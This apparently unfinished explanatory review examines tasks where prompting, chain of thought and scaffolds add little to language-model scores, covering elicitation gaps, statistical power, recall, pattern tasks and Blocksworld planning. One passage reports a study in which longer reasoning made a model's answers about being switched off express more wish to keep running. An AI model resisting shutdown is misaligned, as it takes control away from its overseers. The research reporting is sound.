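# Tasks on which prompting and scaffolding yield little capability gain

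## What prompting and scaffolding can add, and how the gain is measured

Prompting and scaffolding are ways to improve an AI language model's results without retraining it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train a model on an enormous amount of data, then refine it in post-training, partly by rewarding the outputs they want. After that, the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, stay fixed. A user can still change the wording of the request, the number of answers to generate, the tools the model can use, and the program that handles each answer. Such changes have improved results considerably on many tasks, but on others they have added little or made results worse.

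Capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 40% typically means that 40 out of every 100 tasks were solved. The score depends on the test setup as well as the model. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that omits how the tester got the answers is really a claim about a testing configuration.

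Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do through the choice of prompt, sampling, scaffold or further training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends elicitation up to the level that matters for the question being studied, which need not be the maximum. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score as tested and the best score the same model could get with better elicitation.

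That definition doesn't specify which methods testers may use, and it depends on a best obtainable score that nobody can observe. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of a performance gap. A tester who allows such training may therefore find a far larger elicitation gap than one who only rewrites prompts. For prompting and scaffolding, the relevant gap is the one measured with the weights held fixed. Testers know only the best score anyone has found so far, and *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. A measured gap is therefore a lower bound, and researchers disagree about how large the true gaps usually are.

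### Four families of method

The baseline is a single direct answer, which the model writes in response to the question and the tester scores. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements on this baseline into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning. The last of these falls outside prompting and scaffolding because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has a similar list and adds setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. Most of these methods fit into four families: prompts, repeated sampling, self-correction and scaffolds.

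A prompt can add information about the task, such as clearer instructions, the required format or a few solved examples. Unlike these additions, chain-of-thought prompting gives the model space to work through the problem by asking it to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use the written steps to work out its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer clue by clue. A system with reasoning checked pencil, coffee beans and candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

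Repeated sampling works because models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2% and k is 50, that chance is 64%. The share of tasks with at least one correct answer among k attempts is called coverage, or pass@k. A verifier must still find the right answer among the attempts. It can be a test suite, a plan checker, another model or the same one. Where no verifier exists, the tester can take a majority vote, which helps only if the right answer is also the most common one. If a model is right on 30% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer on 50%, a majority vote with enough attempts will be wrong every time. Coverage and majority voting measure different things,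 and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to report which they used.

In self-correction, a model reviews its own draft without any other new information, so it has to notice its own mistakes. An outside signal changes the method considerably. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers under two conditions. In one, the model learned only that the program had saved its answer, and in the other it learned whether the answer was correct. The second condition is oracle feedback, which a user with a real problem often cannot supply.

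A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model. It feeds the model prompts, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. What it adds to a direct answer is contact with the world: the model can run code, open a file or search the web, see the result and act again. Systems that work in such a loop go by the name of agents. Designs vary a good deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning:

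- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives one role the job of breaking up the task, another the job of carrying out the pieces with tools, and another the review.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a whole plan without tools, then hands the plan to a fresh prompt for execution.

These methods use extra computation. Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain of thought took about 10 times as much computation as a direct answer, one agent design about 80 times as much, and a verifier choosing among 100 candidates about 200 times as much. The estimates are for 2023 systems, but with multiples of this size, a small gain from a scaffold may not justify the extra computation.

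Reasoning models make the families harder to separate. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without being asked. The coffee-bean answer came from one run, but in that run the model produced several candidates, checked each and chose one, which is sampling and self-correction on a small scale. If telling such a model to think step by step does not change its score, the likely reason is that it was already doing so, and the result is not evidence about the value of written reasoning. Testers can usually adjust the amount of reasoning, but many do not report the setting. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, so in most of that literature a reader cannot tell what the "direct" baseline was. Starace ran every model with reasoning off, which keeps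 the comparison clean but leaves open whether a separate planner would help as much when a model already plans in its chain of thought.

### Points, ratios and slopes

A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained two percentage points. It has also doubled. The same two points look quite different elsewhere on the scale:

| Score before and after | Gain in points | Successes multiplied by | Failures multiplied by |
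|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 1.02 | 0.50 |

Whether the ratio or the gain in percentage points matters more depends on the use. Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise success needs 50 attempts on average at a 2% success rate and 25 at 4%, so the ratio is the better measure for them. An attacker probing a computer system may be in that position. A firm that wants the job done on the first try still sees 96 failures in 100, down from 98. McFadyen and colleagues report both measures for repeated submission. Scores rose by about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medicine), but the ratio was 1.27 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.40 on HealthBench, where scores started lower.

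Unlike points and ratios, a slope relates the gain to the token budget, which is the total amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues take the score at the largest budget, subtract the score at half that budget and divide by log10(2), about 0.30. This gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and they count anything under 1 as weak growth. In the earlier example, the score rises from 2% to 4%. If the whole rise came from the last doubling of the budget, the slope is about 6.6, which is steep. If the rise was spread evenly over three tenfold increases, the slope is about 0.67 and the growth counts as weak, even though the model solves twice as many tasks.

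Point gains also can't be compared directly across benchmarks, because five points on one may reflect a larger improvement than five on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a given score with an enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated amount C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

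I would be wrong to read those figures as typical of all tasks.

These estimates of the gain come from published results, not new experiments, and a paper that introduces a method tends to test it on tasks where it works. A gain on one benchmark may also be narrow. For example, a calculator improves a model's arithmetic as much as a great deal of extra training would, but it doesn't improve reading comprehension.

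### Floors, ceilings and flat results in between

When a method adds nothing to a score, that result means something different at a starting score of 1%, 40% or 98%.

A benchmark may be too coarse to register an improvement when scores are near zero. Suppose each task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 0.08% of the tasks, and at 80% it completes about 1.2%. A prompt that produced this improvement would remove a third of all step errors. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, however, the model would go from no successes to about one, so scores this low are little evidence about the method or the model.

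A missing capability becomes the more likely explanation for a floor result if partial credit also stays flat, a large number of samples contains no correct answer, and the transcripts show real attempts rather than refusals or formatting errors. If a model fails all 1,000 independent attempts at a task, its success rate per attempt is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

A model that scores 98% with a plain prompt can gain at most two percentage points from any method, so a null result suggests that the plain prompt already brings out the model's capability. The same method might still help on harder tasks of the same kind. Testers call a benchmark saturated once its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

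A performance curve can be flat at either the low or the high end of the scale, so its slope alone does not show how well a model performs. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones, McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest model tested stopped gaining from larger budgets. Their slopes looked alike, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently hit a floor, while Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high rate of completion.

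A mid-range score that stays flat when prompting or scaffolding is added is the most direct evidence of missing capability. A model that stays at 40% could have gained sixty points, and its successes show that it understood the format and could use the tools. The test may still be the cause, since caps on the number of turns, timeouts or poor handling of long contexts can stop a method from working.

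### How large a gain can a null result hide?

Testing on too few tasks can also make a useful method appear to have no benefit. Suppose a tester runs two methods on the same 100 tasks. On 80 tasks, both methods succeed or both fail. Of the other 20, each method solves 10 that the other fails, so the measured difference is 0.

To estimate the uncertainty in that zero, we can score each task +1 if only the new method solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0 and the variance is 20/100, or 0.2. The standard error is √(0.2/100), or about 0.045, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points. With a baseline of 40%, the data are compatible with a true score between 31% and 49% for the new method. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a nine-point gain, which would be well worth having.

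With the same rate of disagreement, a tester using 100 tasks would detect a real gain four times in five only if it were at least about 12 points. The tester would need about 625 tasks to detect a 5-point gain that often. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of test items.

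The guide also recommends that testers who adjust a prompt until it does well on certain tasks report the score on different ones, because the gain may otherwise only reflect fitting to the quirks of the test. As a rule of thumb, it reserves 20–30% of the items for the final score. This makes the problem harder, because a set of 100 tasks then leaves perhaps 25 for the final score, and the interval in the example widens to about plus or minus 18 points.

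Running both methods on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Two separate sets of 100 tasks, with scores near 50%, would give an interval of about 14 points either way instead of 9. Repeating each task reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Better statistical methods can also recover some precision. Using data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST showed in its report AI 800-3 (2026) that statistical mixed models, which can account for differences between test items, often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

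The 20 disagreements may mean that the methods suit different tasks, in which case a rule for choosing between them could add up to 10 points. They may also be due to chance, since running the same method twice will give different results on some tasks. Only repeated runs of each method can show which explanation is right.

Noise can create apparent gains as well as hide real ones. Starace measures the effect of scaffolds as the best score minus the worst among three, which can never be negative. Three equally good scaffolds would still show a gap on a finite set of questions, so the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 on GAIA's Level 2, with an interval just above zero, is weak evidence of any difference. The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same level is too large for noise alone to explain, but it excludes runs affected by a software defect. Including those runs and counting failed ones as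 wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than the design of the loop.

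## Chain of thought: which tasks gain from written reasoning

Chain of thought helps because of how language models compute. Most of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the network can compare a token with all earlier tokens at once, but each layer can use only the results from the layers below it. A model with 80 layers therefore gets about 80 rounds of computation per token, however hard the question is.

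Writing gets around this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can then start from a result that the previous pass reached only in its last layers. Suppose a question lists 200 swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the order left by the previous one, so a model that writes down the order after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time. A model that answers at once has to fit the whole calculation into its layers. It may still be able to do this by merging the swaps in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on for eight rounds, but the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed.

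According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC0, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, which is enough for the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

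Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of layers and T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Roughly, each written token holds the output of one gate. In their experiments, chain of thought also helped networks with few layers solve inherently serial problems.

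These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep model may well answer a short serial question in one pass. It is widely conjectured, but not proven, that TC0 is smaller than the classes that chain of thought opens up. The extra steps also don't have to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that get more rounds of computation by running their layers repeatedly on their own internal state.

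The account predicts gains on tasks where each step needs the result of the previous one, such as long arithmetic. It gives no reason to expect gains on tasks that depend on recalling a fact or recognising a pattern. This second prediction is weaker, because no theorem rules out that written text helps recall in some other way.

### Where the gains fell in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) published the largest test of this prediction on the models of 2024, *To CoT or not to CoT*. They searched all 4,642 papers from three of that year's research conferences and kept 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded models fine-tuned for chain of thought, external tools, and methods that call the model several times.

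Chain of thought added 14.2 points on average on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, taken together, the average score went from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't count that as a win, since chain of thought also uses more computation. They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, with these averages:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
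|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (inference from everyday language) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The commonsense result is informative because the models started at about 75%, well short of a ceiling, and still gained less than a point.

Most of the gain on MMLU, a broad exam in the knowledge category, seems to have come from calculation, so the category's 4.2-point gain is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. As much as 95% of MMLU's gain came from questions with an equals sign. The test is a little circular, because a model that reasons by calculating will write equals signs, but it does show which questions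 produced the gain.

The mathematical average also includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Nine of the models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o mini, scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt, which is about what guessing would give. We can't tell from those runs whether written steps help on hard science questions.

The most direct check on the mechanism separated planning from execution. Models first turned a problem into a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. In one condition the model then answered straight from the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third an external program ran it. For many models and datasets, having the plan accounted for little of the improvement over a direct answer, and working through it accounted for much more. The external program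 did better still in most settings. These results fit the serial account. Written steps mainly help a model carry out a computation, so a model that can call a calculator or a logic solver has less need of them. Sprague and colleagues did not cover long-horizon planning, so their averages don't show how well prompts work on puzzles such as Blocksworld, where a solver has to restack blocks in a given order.

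### When the model already writes the steps

Many later models reason in writing without being asked, which complicates the comparison. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction to think step by step on a 198-question subset of GPQA, with 25 runs per question in each condition. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, and their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20–80% longer. A later newsletter, *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), gives the gains as 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini. With only 198 questions, the true gain behind figures like these could be zero or several points.

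The reasoning models wrote out their steps in both conditions, so their small gain doesn't show whether hard science questions need written steps. In their commonsense runs, Sprague and colleagues checked where the answer appeared in the output and found that the direct prompt did produce direct answers. The flat score there is therefore evidence that written steps add little on commonsense tasks. Meincke and colleagues similarly find that, among models without built-in reasoning, the prompt helps more if the model doesn't work step by step by default.

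When an instruction to reason step by step doesn't raise a model's score, a tester can find out why by turning reasoning off. Suppose the model scores 60% with or without the instruction. If it still scores 60% with reasoning off, the written steps add nothing on this task. If it falls to 30%, the steps add a lot, and the instruction was redundant because the model already reasons by default.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early version of this test on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. ChatGPT models had begun to write out their reasoning unprompted, so the experimenters told them to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. Without written reasoning, the models were less accurate but still solved a great majority of the puzzles.

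The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models may keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. A setting that switches reasoning off is more reliable than an instruction, where the developer provides one.

### Recalling facts

Recall is where the serial account most needs checking on newer models, because a single fact doesn't seem to require a chain of operations. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without any access to outside sources. One of their benchmarks was SimpleQA, which has questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. For six models they also compared reasoning with little or no reasoning:

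| Model on SimpleQA | Correct, reasoning off → on | Share of attempted answers that were correct, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 8% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 5% → 10% |

The last column follows from the published rates of right and wrong answers. It matters because most of the models were allowed to abstain, so a score could rise just because a model answered more often. This explains nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain but not GPT-5's, since GPT-5 got more questions right and fewer wrong.

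So written steps do improve recall in some models, contrary to the simple prediction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had stored facts that it failed to use when answering quickly. Perhaps writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, though their experiment doesn't test this. The two Qwen3 models, which are far smaller, gave no more correct answers with reasoning, probably because they hadn't stored the facts.

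The gains were larger on FRAMES, a benchmark that often requires several facts in sequence. One question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, so the model needs the year before it can look for the album. With reasoning on, GPT-5's score rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Part of the gain came from answering more often, because GPT-5 declined 75% of the questions with minimal reasoning. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%.

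Once a model was reasoning at all, reasoning longer rarely helped. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing from medium to high. Gemini 2.5 improved with a larger reasoning allowance, but mainly because the smallest allowances cut off its reasoning before it had finished.

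Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with a result from information theory. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T all the text it writes, and R its final answer. Without outside sources, the text depends only on the question and the model, and the final answer depends only on the question and the text. It follows that

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can lose information about the correct answer or preserve it, but it can't create any. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance of an error is at least

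1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

For example, a person's birthday has 365 possible dates. In bits, log 365 is about 8.5 and log 2 is 1. If the model has no information about the date, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the chain of thought. This bound is loose, since a guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. If the model has four bits of information, the minimum error rate falls to 41%.

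This bound explains why the improvement has to stop somewhere, but not why GPT-5 did so much better with some reasoning than with almost none, because it also applies to direct answers. A test with a search tool supports this interpretation. On 200 questions that called for hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned longer with search. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

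Longer reasoning often made wrong answers more common on the other benchmarks too. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on that benchmark were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. One of its transcripts shows how this can happen. The model tentatively suggested a year, invented several supporting details, and then said it was "fairly sure." Each detail became part of the text that the next tokens depended on, which is the same feedback that makes chain of thought useful for arithmetic.

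### Recognising patterns

Written steps can also lower scores on pattern recognition. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller open model on abstract pattern puzzles and found no overall gain from chain of thought. On one multiple-choice set, every model did worse with it.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models scaled-up versions of six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people perform worse. Chain of thought greatly reduced the models' performance on three of the tasks.

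In the first of these, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with a direct answer and 64.4% with chain of thought, where guessing gives 50%. On a subset of 440 problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is a better measure of the effect than this 36-point gap, which compares two different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss with chain of thought.

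In the face-recognition task, models had to pick the same person out of five similar-looking candidates, and all six models tested did worse when they reasoned first. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The difference for one of the weaker models was well within chance, and two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

The vehicle task shows the mechanism most clearly. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get every label right. With chain of thought it needed 12.5, and after 15 passes it still averaged only eight correct labels out of ten, as expected from a model that follows the 80% rule. Prompting the models to match licence plates removed the disadvantage.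 The model could use the right method in writing, but by default it wrote about the general rule and based its answer on that.

Chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical inconsistencies from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, presumably because models were trained on much formal logic and the human participants weren't. It mostly helped with choosing the best of four apartments described by 80 features each, which are too many for people to remember but fit easily in a prompt. On a puzzle about tilting cups of water, no difference was distinguishable from chance, though a test of only 100 problems could have missed a moderate effect.

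To check whether the psychology literature was a useful guide, Liu and colleagues compared their results with random draws from Sprague's data. None of the 100,000 draws had an average loss as large as theirs. I think that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 50 comparisons behind it come from only six tasks and aren't independent. Human difficulty with verbal thinking seems useful for deciding where to look for losses, but a poor basis for predicting whether a particular task will show one.

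### Longer reasoning in later models

Reasoning models from 2025 also lose accuracy on some tasks when they reason longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks meant to expose such losses and ran nine models on them. These tasks differ from Liu's, so the results don't show whether the same models would still fail on hidden grammars or faces.

The study varied the length of the model's reasoning in two ways. The controlled version assigned the model a reasoning budget. The natural version sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled version shows that extra reasoning causes errors. A model tends to write more when it runs into trouble, so the longest of the five answers might be the worst even if length itself did no harm.

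In the simplest task, models read about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and had to say how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning but dropped to around 85–90% as its reasoning budget grew. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probabilities, it fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural version, where the model chose how long to reason, so its longer answers may have been a result of confusion as much as a cause.

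In a variant, the question resembled a famous paradox. One example began like the birthday paradox, with "a room" full of people, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. In the controlled version, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. A few solved examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Results for the other models were mixed.

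The logic puzzles in the same study are the hardest case for the serial account to explain, because they require long chains of deduction, yet in the natural version longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Results in the controlled version were much less consistent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as the budget grew, and o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. In the longest transcripts, the model often tests every possible arrangement and questions deductions it has already made. Those answers were probably both long and wrong because the model lost track of its reasoning. If so, the result is not evidence against the value of written steps on such puzzles.

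Gema and colleagues also tested models on AI safety questions, including a set about being switched off. On that set, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish to keep running fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed weak or noisy trends. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length, so the losses are limited to certain kinds of task.

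Distracting material seems to matter more generally. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking of five answers by length on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. With misleading material added to the prompt, longer answers were worse on all four, for every model. The ranking has the same weakness as before, but the experimenters controlled the distractors, so the change between conditions is harder to dismiss.

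The evidence that written reasoning does harm is stronger for questions about what other people believe or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on such questions, and that capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem. Moderate amounts of reasoning worked best. The failures arose partly because models worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Models were less likely to choose a wrong option when they had to reach their own answer before comparing it with the options.

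Sprague's models gained less than a point on commonsense questions. *BrainBench* (2026) suggests that newer models gain on some commonsense questions and lose on others, which an average close to zero can hide. Extended thinking helped where a literal reading was wrong and the model had to consider the social context. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes had the right answer first and then abandoned it while reasoning.

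## Planning: teaching a procedure in the prompt

Some of the best-known negative results on prompting come from planning puzzles, even though planning ought to suit written reasoning, because each action starts from the situation the last one left. In a classical planning problem, the solver receives a full description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The effects of the actions don't depend on chance.

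A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment, such as "block A is on the table". An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table one at a time. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) gives the rule for picking up a block. The block must be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, so it is no longer empty and the block is no longer on the table. The other three actions are putting a block down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it.

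Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give a three-block example. Block A starts on top of B, and C stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with B at the bottom, C in the middle and A on top. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table |
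| 2 | Put A down | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up C | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 4 | Stack C on B | C is on B; A is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; C is on B |
| 6 | Stack A on C | A is on C, which is on B |

A computer program can check such a plan without knowing the answer. It goes through the plan in order, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, updates the list of facts and compares the final state with the goal. If the plan left out step 2, the check would fail at "pick up C", because the hand would still be holding A. Any valid plan counts as correct, even if it has unnecessary steps. Researchers usually write the problems in a formal notation called PDDL and check the plans with a program called VAL.

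Blocksworld also has a simple method that always works, which is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

*PlanBench* (2022) tests language models on problems of this kind. Its most widely used set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 actions to solve. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. The change doesn't affect conventional planning software, which never uses the meaning of a name, but a language model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks loses that help.

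*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports scores for ten models without built-in reasoning. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none of the models tested on the disguised problems reached 5%. Adding a solved example to the prompt did not reliably help. On the ordinary problems, it lowered Llama's score to 47.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 59.3% to 48.1%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about three points.

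GPT-4 also received a translation of the disguised names. With it, GPT-4 solved 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. If the strange names had been the only obstacle, the translation should have brought the two figures close together.

### From "think step by step" to a worked procedure

A more ambitious prompt would explain how to solve the problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether this works, using prompts that ran from very general to very specific:

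- The plain prompt states the problem in English.
- Zero-shot chain of thought adds the sentence "let's think step by step".
- The progression proof explains what makes a plan valid and gives solved examples. Each action comes with the state before it, the reason it is possible and the state after it. This format would suit any planning problem.
- The universal algorithm demonstrates the method of taking every tower apart and rebuilding. It covers all of Blocksworld.
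- The stacking prompt covers only table-to-stack problems, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.
- Lexicographic stacking is narrower still, with towers whose blocks always follow alphabetical order.

For comparison, they also used prompts with solved examples but no reasoning.

In one experiment, each prompt faced the kind of problem it was written for. In the other, most of the prompts faced the same 261 table-to-stack problems, so only the prompt varied. These problems are about as easy as planning gets. The goal already says which block goes on which, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The percentages solved were:

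| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Solved examples from all of Blocksworld | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Solved table-to-stack examples | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

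GPT-4 solved three more problems out of 261 when told to think step by step, a difference that could easily be chance. Having it write out the state before and after every action helped little more, and the same prompt seems to have lowered Claude 3 Opus's score. The large gains all came from the two prompts that include instructions for building a tower.

To work on these problems, a prompt had to contain a method, but the method could be general. The universal algorithm raised GPT-4 from 3.8% to 51.3%, and for Claude 3 Opus it beat the stacking prompt by more than 12 points. These results don't support the paper's claim that only the most specific prompt comes near the full improvement. The stacking prompt led by 8 points for GPT-4 and 3.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, but those leads may be noise. With 261 problems, the 95% interval for the difference between two such scores is roughly ±8 points if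 we treat the runs as independent samples, so the universal algorithm's lead for Claude 3 Opus probably isn't noise.

GPT-4's elicitation gap on this set was therefore at least 55 points when only the prompt could change. This is a strange result, because the paper is often cited as evidence that prompting is weak. However, the gain required someone who already knew how to solve the problem and could have written the same method as a short program that never makes a mistake.

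### Taller towers

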